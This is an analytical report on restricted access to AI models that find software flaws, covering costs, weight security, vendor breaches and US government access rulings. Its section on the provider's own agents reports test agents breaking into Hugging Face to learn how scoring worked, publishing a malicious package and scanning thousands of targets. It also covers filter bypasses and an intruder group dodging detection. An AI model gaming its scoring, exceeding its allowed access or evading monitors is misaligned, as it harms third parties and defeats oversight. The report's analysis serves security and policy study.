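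For independent researchers, the terms of access can matter as much as the model's abilities. Their income often depends on being first to report a flaw, and their sessions may contain unreported flaws or a client's code. Until October, Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts had an assurance that OpenAI would not train on this material, because a security setting they had to turn on automatically switched training off (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*). OpenAI then emailed them to say that from 29 November it would use their sessions to improve its models regardless of that setting.

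Johnson reports that some members feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI later promised an opt-out and said it would use the data only to prevent abuse, which would meet that objection if the company keeps its promises. However, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the original email left open whether the company would filter out unpatched flaws and how long it would keep the sessions.

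According to the same email, individuals would lose Blue access through the API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to the model, from 20 November. They could still use Blue in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but a researcher whose own scanning software relied on the API would need a business account. Business accounts were also exempt from the new data rule, so both changes favoured people backed by a company.

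Other losses come from faster bug-hunting in general rather than from restricted access. Arga Reksapati, an Indonesian student, found three of the eight security flaws fixed in one update of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool. He earned nothing for them because curl had just stopped paying bounties after people flooded it with unchecked AI reports. Elektroniktidningen's *”Vår” buggjägare äntligen lönad* reports that he also found three more flaws that someone else had already reported. Wider access to strong models would probably increase such duplicates.

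Insiders' discoveries can have a similar effect. In May, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for working exploits. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that the patch broke the contestants' exploits, which helped Firefox users but undid weeks of the contestants' preparation. Mosk's evidence that researchers moved to other vendors' code suggests that many can adapt.

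Outsiders still find flaws that insiders miss. Anthropic later paid Reksapati $3,700 for finding a high-severity flaw in Anthropic's own code. Elektroniktidningen took this as a sign that Mythos had missed the flaw.

### Running costs

Access is of little use to people who cannot pay for it. The estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models dates from Mythos Preview. Forrester lists its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. If smaller models' prices had not changed, the ratio would now be about 12 or lower.

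Suppose a model reads 200 million tokens and writes 10 million while searching a large program for flaws. The search would cost $2,500, with $2,000 for reading and $500 for writing. A smaller model at a twelfth of the price could make 12 passes for the same money. If each pass independently had a 15% chance of finding a particular flaw, 12 passes would find it about 86% of the time. But if the smaller model is not capable of finding the flaw, more passes would not help.

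Hacktron AI, a small security firm, claims that repeated runs of smaller models can find more flaws for the money in most applications. In its own tests, though, two frontier models adapted a working exploit to a new target, while three open models failed. Hacktron sells scanning services, so it has an interest in the first claim, but both the claim and the test results fit the wider evidence that open models are closer to frontier models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A small firm without restricted access therefore loses more if it sells simulated attacks than if it reviews code.

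Prices can also be hard to predict. When OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, it published no price list, and customers had to ask for a scan or contact the sales team. In *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Forrester expected buyers to pay for usage on top of their existing security contracts. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidies, but these are for essential services, not small security firms.

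### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers who lack strong models still receive reports of flaws that other people find using those models. They have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix, often as volunteers. If their own model refuses to build an exploit, they must reproduce the flaw by hand, although the person who reported it used AI to do so.

Reports on curl's GitHub page rose tenfold between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Elektroniktidningen. Most of that increase came before Glasswing, so restricted access did not cause it. Public tools were enough to overload a project, and a programme that gives a few searchers a better tool can add to the load.

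Maintainers have responded by asking more of people who report flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, asked submitters to check AI-generated reports and help with the repair. He also treats any flaw found with AI as already public. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now wants a working demonstration with each report to its own bounty program. That rule screens out invented flaws, but it is hardest for honest researchers whose models refuse to write exploits.

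OpenAI designed Patch the Planet, its project with Trail of Bits, to reduce this burden. Security engineers check each finding before it reaches a maintainer, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains. The program began with 19 open-source projects in June and had reached 68 by late October. Maintainers of other projects have to check findings themselves.

### Hospitals and utilities

For a hospital, the terms of access may be a bigger obstacle than the filters. On 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing. These organisations could keep that protection by staying on older models.

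Anthropic required data retention because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, according to JetStream Security, which sells AI security products. JetStream notes that the rule was especially awkward for organisations bound by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or by a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Anthropic began to relax the requirement in September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new safeguard system will eventually offer enterprises the privacy of zero data retention. Hospitals with zero-data-retention agreements therefore had to choose between confidentiality and the better model for at least three months.

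Utilities depend on specialised software that few outsiders examine. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, used a restricted OpenAI model to test a mock power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, the devices that cut off part of a grid when something goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that trips circuit breakers. A utility that cannot get such a model has to wait for a firm like Dragos to test its equipment.

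Many of these organisations could get help through OpenAI's partner programme "without having to build and run their own specialized cyber AI programs", in the company's words (quoted by Cyber Daily). They would still have to install the fixes themselves.

### Restricted access in biology

Forrester lists approved biology researchers among the first users of Mythos 5, alongside Glasswing partners and the US government. Biologists without approval have to use Fable, with its filters.

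The 40% fall in biology blocks on Fable 5.2 is not enough to determine how much legitimate research the filters still prevent. If the fall applied equally to legitimate requests, filters that used to stop 10 of every 100 would now stop six, and filters that used to stop 50 would now stop 30. A vaccine researcher could work around six blocks in every 100 requests but might give up on the model at 30.

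Other people's work also helps an excluded biologist less than it helps an excluded software user. A fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, while a result from an approved laboratory helps an outsider only if it bears on the same disease or method. But admitting the wrong person could be much worse in biology, because no software update can undo the harm. Tighter restrictions may therefore be justified there, even though those refused lose more.

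### Whether early access entrenches large firms

Early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which both sell security products, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Critics of restricted access worry that such firms will use their early access to win customers whom smaller rivals cannot serve as quickly.

Early access can be a large advantage. A manager at SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said in OpenAI's announcement that in under a day, the model finished work that earlier models had not managed in weeks. Early users can also influence the product. OpenAI reduced refusals in GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers had complained about its predecessor. Requirements such as security keys, legal statements and approved networks add costs that a large company can spread over more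 customers than a small one can.

The lead may also not last. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers within weeks, so the first firms' advantage over other members could be short. Small firms can still build on public and open models. Hacktron offers a $350 automated test, which the company itself compares with $4,000 tests from two competitors.

The evidence so far covers who gets the models, but entrenchment is a claim about what happens to the market afterwards. Evidence for it would be that small firms without access lost contracts or closed while their approved rivals grew, provided that firms of similar size with access did better.

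### Benefits from other people's patches

Supporters of restriction reply that outsiders benefit from fixes they didn't help make. Their best example is Firefox. OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and a Mozilla engineer told OpenAI that the model had "helped us ship fixes to millions of users". Those users didn't need access to the model. The reply is strong for widely used software with an active maintainer, which probably includes much of what an ordinary person runs.

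It is weaker for software that no chosen partner maintains. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and built exploits for 948 flaws, or about $1,300 per exploit, excluding staff and repairs. Justicz paid a similar amount if "several" meant four or five. Searching a smaller program could therefore be affordable, but somebody has to choose to search it, and a provider spending its own money will naturally start with Linux.

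Many organisations outside the restricted programmes can still search their own code with public tools, though with a weaker model or stricter filters. According to CyberMaterial, OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, and human reviewers had marked about 70,000 findings as fixed. Patch the Planet has only 68 projects, though they include some of the most widely used.

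No partner will fix the scripts a water company wrote for its own pumps, or a password that an employee never changed. When the manufacturer of old equipment has closed or stopped supporting it, a better model could find the flaw, but nobody would publish a patch, so the owner would have to isolate the equipment or replace it.

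## Compromise of the provider

A break-in at a restricted programme can harm even the organisations that the programme leaves out. An intruder might target the model, its access controls, or the flaws that defenders have used it to find. Restriction makes all of these more valuable. If ten companies sold similar hacking models to anyone, stealing one would save a criminal some money, but stealing a model that only one company has could put the thief months ahead of most defenders.

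When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentive to steal the company's model weights had gone up significantly. It also quoted the writer Kelsey Piper, who said that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of".

### Five kinds of loss

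The table separates five losses that people often group together as a "breach".

| Loss | What the intruder gets | How it happens | Likely actors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the hosted model | The model's answers, until someone notices | Misuse or theft of an account | Curious insiders, criminals, states | Close the account; copied exploits remain |
| Theft of the weights | A permanent private copy | A break-in, or help from an insider | Mainly states | None; defenders can only repair faster |
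| Copying through outputs | A new model with some of the same skills | Training on large numbers of answers | Rival developers | Block the accounts; the copy remains |
| Theft of unpatched findings | A list of flaws, perhaps with exploits | A break-in at the provider, a partner or a software maker | Ransomware groups, intelligence agencies | Patch the flaws on the list |
| Tampering | Influence over what defenders trust and install | Changes to the model, its answers or its patches | States, insiders | Restore a clean version and recheck earlier work |

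These losses differ most in what the provider can do afterwards. Someone using a hosted model without permission needs the provider's servers for every request, so the provider can end the misuse by closing the account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model privately, with no logs and no filters outside the model. Stolen findings lose value over time because each patch protects everyone who installs it from one flaw.

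Running stolen weights takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them. Using a stolen list of flaws with working exploits requires neither, so a ransomware group would probably prefer the list.

### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of unauthorised use began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

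One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment and training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool. Weaknesses at two other organisations therefore helped outsiders reach a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public.

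The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

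Anthropic gave more detail in a Risk Report in August, which the security blog rud.is summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had reached model weights or customer data. The dates and the vendor's role match the press reports, so this is very probably the same incident, although the accounts differ slightly on how the group got in.

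Anthropic responded quickly, but only after the access had gone unnoticed for about two weeks. The group had reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. A filter for dangerous requests won't catch someone who asks the model to build a website, so the provider also has to check whether the person asking should have access.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributed the incident to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls. The vendor had access as a supplier to Anthropic, not as one of the chosen defenders, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have kept the group out.

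The incident is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because the group could use the model without reaching them. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence. A state might have found the same weakness at the vendor, but taking the weights would have required a different and probably much harder intrusion. The incident also does not show that the weights were safe, since the group is not known to have tried to steal them.

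### Contractors, partners and evaluators

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a larger failure involving its vendors. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from vendors supplying human feedback for training ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

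Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to rud.is, the classifier flagged 62 that were not part of authorised safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The 50,000 contractors far outnumber the people most readers would picture when a company describes tightly controlled access, although nobody broke in and the contractors were not using Mythos under a defender programme.

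Chosen partners can also come under suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, joined Glasswing in early June and lost access within days over alleged ties to China. Later that month, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source who said the US government suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, noted that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Unlike the April access, the suspected use is unconfirmed.

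Outside evaluators present a harder choice because they sometimes need deeper access than customers do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. White-box access allows full inspection and further training of the model.

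Deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss, but it also creates more opportunities for tampering, reverse engineering and theft. Charnock and colleagues think providers can probably manage these risks. For example, evaluators can use temporary accounts to run their tools through a controlled interface that records what they do and doesn't give them the weights. Refusing them access would reduce the risks, but outsiders would then have to take the provider's claims about a restricted model largely on trust.

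### Securing the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Every level describes the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

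| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models, is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The August Risk Report placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days outside the standard's scope, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. ASL-3 is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, although SL3 also covers insiders.

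Other ratings are less definite. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. ailabwatch, a newsletter that criticises AI companies' safety plans, reports that Google DeepMind recommends protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The newsletter complains that the company gives no details and has no mechanism to hold itself to the recommendation.

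According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in February changed SL4 from a company commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic argued that it could fall behind if it alone met such requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of protection is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

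The Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, a list of approved programs, and limits on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell where the weaknesses are.

Limits on outbound data help because weights are very large files. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief who could send out 100 megabytes a second could copy them in less than three hours. With a limit of one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone who can switch it off, so it needs to work alongside the other controls.

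Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes more ambitious plans. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, though without the matching physical protection, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. To serve customers, a hosted model still has to receive requests and send answers, so the provider can narrow the model's connection to the outside world but cannot remove it.

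Anthropic aims to complete most of a wider set of security improvements by July 2027. It expects to remain highly protected against "most attackers" but does not guarantee that its defences will work against future attackers. According to its August report, the task is getting harder because new data centres create more places to attack, often with uneven security, and because attackers also benefit from better models.

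Several groups are working on the highest level of security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state hackers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a US national programme to reach the same goal.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect what a developer's staff know. RAND has extended its security levels to "algorithmic insights", the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A rival that steals them still has to train a model, but it might need far less time and money.

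### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require breaking into the provider's systems. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the copier collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and the model trained on them improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology.

Anthropic's main defence is to hide how the model reasons. Users see a summary of the reasoning, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also rewrites the notes it produces between steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

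Restricting access helps more against distillation than against weight theft, because distillation requires many answers from the model and a small group of vetted users is easier to watch. Fable 5 probably got these defences first because anyone could use it. If Graphistry's suspicion about GLM-5.2 is correct, though, copiers can already learn a lot from the models that developers sell to everyone.

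### The stock of unpatched flaws

Defenders who search faster than they repair build up a stock of known flaws. Once such a programme has settled into a steady rate, the size of the stock is:

open flaws = new findings per day × average days until repair

Suppose members find 1,000 serious flaws a month and take 110 days to repair each one, the typical time in Mosk's data. About 3,600 flaws will be unrepaired at any moment. If repairs took 30 days, the number would be about 1,000. Faster patching therefore protects users and leaves less for an intruder to steal.

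A US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A foreign intelligence service might value a list of those vulnerabilities more than the model itself. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend that any government agreement with a developer also cover the security of findings about federal networks.

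The provider can leave the details of findings with the software's owner, keep different customers' findings apart and delete them once the flaws are fixed. But it also wants records to catch misuse. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attackers using stolen customer accounts against those customers only by comparing many requests over time. The 30 days of data that make such detection possible may also contain descriptions of unpatched flaws.

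Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Every organisation that receives the details of a vulnerability is another place from which someone could steal them, but an operator that isn't told cannot disconnect a vulnerable machine while it waits for the patch. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, recounts his objection to Anthropic's confidentiality agreements, which he said stopped Glasswing members from sharing vulnerability information responsibly with organisations they trusted.

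### Tampering with what defenders receive

An intruder who can change the model, its answers or its suggested patches could do harm without stealing anything. The model might, for instance, miss one type of flaw or suggest a patch that creates a new vulnerability. Defenders would have little reason to suspect tampering, because they would be using an approved tool from a trusted provider.

Human review offers some protection, but faulty patches still get through, as they did in OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits. Those faults were accidental, but someone planting a flaw would try to make it look just as ordinary.

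Anthropic has a prototype that tests whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, and it now also attaches digital signatures to the text that models exchange with its internal systems. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless error so far. Such checks can detect whether someone changed an answer after the model produced it or substituted another model. They would not help if someone had altered the approved weights themselves or corrupted the training.

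Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that malicious changes to a model's weights should count as a critical safety incident, just like theft of the weights. Tampering may take longer to fix than theft, because the provider has to find out when it began and defenders have to recheck every scan and patch since then.

### Harm from the provider's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, with no human attacker involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

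OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three similar incidents. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, one published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and one scanned about 9,000 targets. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment gave the models internet access.

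Withholding a model from the public does not prevent this kind of harm, because developers run their strongest models internally before release and often remove the safeguards for testing. Developers can reduce the risk with better isolation and monitoring. Rud.is notes that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in a category of traffic where its monitor checked only 0.2% of exchanges.

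### Whether fewer users mean less risk

A short list of defenders reduces some of the exposure. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies had access to Mythos in April, and argued that each addition made a leak more likely. Some evidence also suggests that restriction has kept the strongest models away from criminals. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all less capable than Mythos. But the report presents only some of the cases Anthropic knows about, and Anthropic may have missed others.

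Giving fewer customers access leaves fewer accounts to steal, but it also makes each one more valuable to attackers. Suppose a provider cuts its accounts from 10,000 to 1,000. If attackers try as hard as before to steal each one, thefts fall by 90%. If they try harder and succeed ten times as often per account, the number of thefts stays the same, and each thief gets something that is harder to obtain elsewhere. Nobody has measured how strongly attackers respond to scarcity, so the effect of a shorter list is uncertain, even on account theft.

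The number of customers affects the risk of weight theft even less, because customers never hold the weights. Supporters of restriction can reply to critics that the weights of a broadly released hosted model can be stolen too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one set of weights, so a thief who took them from a server running the public model would also have the restricted one.

This reply shows that the weights would need protecting even without restriction, but the thief's incentive still depends on what people can get legally. Anthropic acknowledged in August that stricter customer checks and better defences against copying make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. If the public could use the full model without filters, a thief would gain mainly privacy and independence from the provider. If the public version were filtered, the thief would also gain the blocked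 capabilities. However, serving millions of people takes more data centres than serving a few hundred organisations, and each site that holds the weights is another place to attack.

The value of stolen weights also falls as open models improve. A thief who copied Mythos Preview in April would have had an advantage for four to five months, until GLM-5.3 offered similar skill at writing exploits. By September that copy would have been worth much less, and a thief would have wanted Mythos 5 instead. A provider that keeps releasing stronger restricted models therefore always has something worth stealing.

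## Political control of access

A provider can lose control of its model without a theft, because a government can tell it whom to serve. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models and then decided which customers could try a new one from OpenAI. Officials said this protected national security, while critics said appointees were favoring some companies over others. Both views depend on how much say a government should have over who gets access.

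### The case for public authority

When Anthropic chose which power and water companies would get its strongest model first, it made a national security decision that nobody had elected it to make. It also had a commercial interest in the result. A company has reasons to favour large customers and keep a profitable model on sale, while many of the people an attack would harm are not its customers. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in June that AI of this class "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026). If she is right, one firm should not make the decision alone.

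Governments also know about threats that a company cannot see. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant works for a foreign state, or that a criminal group is preparing to attack hospitals. Anthropic abruptly removed SK Telecom from Glasswing over alleged Chinese ties, which suggests that the company had missed something in its first check.

A public rule can also bind every developer. A company that withholds a dangerous model on its own may lose sales to competitors who release theirs, but a law can prevent that.

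Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic wrote this on the day the government blocked Anthropic's models, so it was objecting to how officials had used their power. In one respect, it wanted the government to have a stronger power than the administration had claimed ten days earlier.

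### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI security on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Companies can therefore influence the rules meant to control them.

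The text he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are strong enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests. Developers can then volunteer to do three things:

- ask whether a model under development is covered
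- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government.

Under the text, the government gets access before the chosen defenders, so a full 30-day review could delay them. Press reports described the 30 days differently, as a review before public release. Defenders had a head start of four to five months over the public with Mythos Preview, and a 30-day delay would have taken up a fifth to a quarter of it.

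The NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how agencies use the models but doesn't specify them. An agency that found a valuable flaw during its 30 days would have a reason to keep it secret.

Other parts of the order would widen access. The government's cybersecurity agency is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators can coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. Market demand alone has done little for these hospitals, banks and utilities, which is a good argument for a public role.

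The framework was due by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It could build on voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. But it preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) told companies that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

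### Tests for political capture

Political capture turns the power over access away from its public purpose. An official might cut off a company for criticising the government, reward a donor with early access, or threaten an ally during trade talks. Lawful regulation can impose equally heavy costs on a company, so the size of the cost cannot separate the two. Five features of the procedure are more useful:

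- **Legal basis.** A published law gives the official this power, and the decision stays within it.
- **Stated reasons.** The people affected get enough detail to answer the charge.
- **Equal treatment.** Officials apply the same standard to similar models and similar applicants.
- **Appeal.** Somebody independent of the official can overturn the decision.
- **Time limit.** The decision ends on a set date unless the official justifies renewing it.

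A decision can fail these tests without being corrupt, for example when officials who believe an attack is imminent act first and explain later. It can also pass them and still be an abuse, as when a legislature writes a general rule that in practice applies to only one disfavoured company. The tests are useful mainly because a procedure that meets all five makes abuse harder to carry out and easier to detect.

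### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, it received the Commerce Department's directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export, so the directive could apply to staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

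CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once with a rule about foreigners. It had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people and presumably could not establish all their nationalities that evening.

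Anthropic's other models were unaffected. Early users of Mythos Preview, the April model, kept it, even though Anthropic had considered it too dangerous to release. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly lost its access. Who kept access depended on which models the directive named, and had little to do with how much harm each user could do.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", reportedly about 100 organisations. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

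Officials cleared Mythos, the more dangerous model, before Fable, the filtered one. That order makes sense if they mainly feared that strangers would get past Fable's filters, since Fable was open to anyone. A vetted defender using Mythos has no need to bypass anything.

#### Reasons on each side

The government's published reasons lack detail. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with officials to address the risks and had made "significant progress", but he did not say what the company had changed. A department spokesman said the government had protected both security and America's lead in AI. Press reports add two concerns. One was the bypass that Amazon researchers had demonstrated on Fable 5, and Nolan reported in *Fortune* that Amazon's warning led to the shutdown. The other was an unconfirmed suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

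Anthropic replied that the directive gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the bypass consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a bypass. It argued that recalling models for a weakness this narrow would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

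Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). This supports Anthropic on the technical point, but Stamos could not assess classified evidence. Anthropic also took the weakness seriously enough to train a new filter against the reported method before Fable returned.

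A ban on foreigners is a poor response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same method. It makes more sense as a response to concerns about China. The government may also have chosen the ban because it could use export controls, which apply to foreigners, but had no statute for recalling an unsafe model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. It objected to such vetting becoming normal practice but said uncertainty about the model's risks justified a gradual release.

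The framework for voluntary review was still incomplete. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but its main rival had just lost two models for two weeks. A request made under those conditions can work much like an order, and a company that complies has nothing to challenge in court.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan bill on AI, complained that officials were deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The table compares the three government actions with the five tests.

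| Test | Executive order, 2 June | Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Published; participation voluntary | Export controls, citing national security authorities | A request, before the framework was complete |
| Stated reasons | Published aims; classified tests | No details in the letter; verbal evidence | A general concern about hacking |
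| Equal treatment | One threshold, set in secret | Two models from one company | About 20 unnamed customers; no public criteria |
| Appeal | Creates no enforceable rights | Negotiation with officials | No known route for rejected customers |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | None made public; lasted 18 days | None made public; "coming weeks", in OpenAI's words |

The executive order is the best of the three because it has a public text and a fixed maximum period. The directive had the clearest legal force but was the least well explained. Defenders left off the list for GPT-5.6 Sol could not find out why and had no public order to object to.

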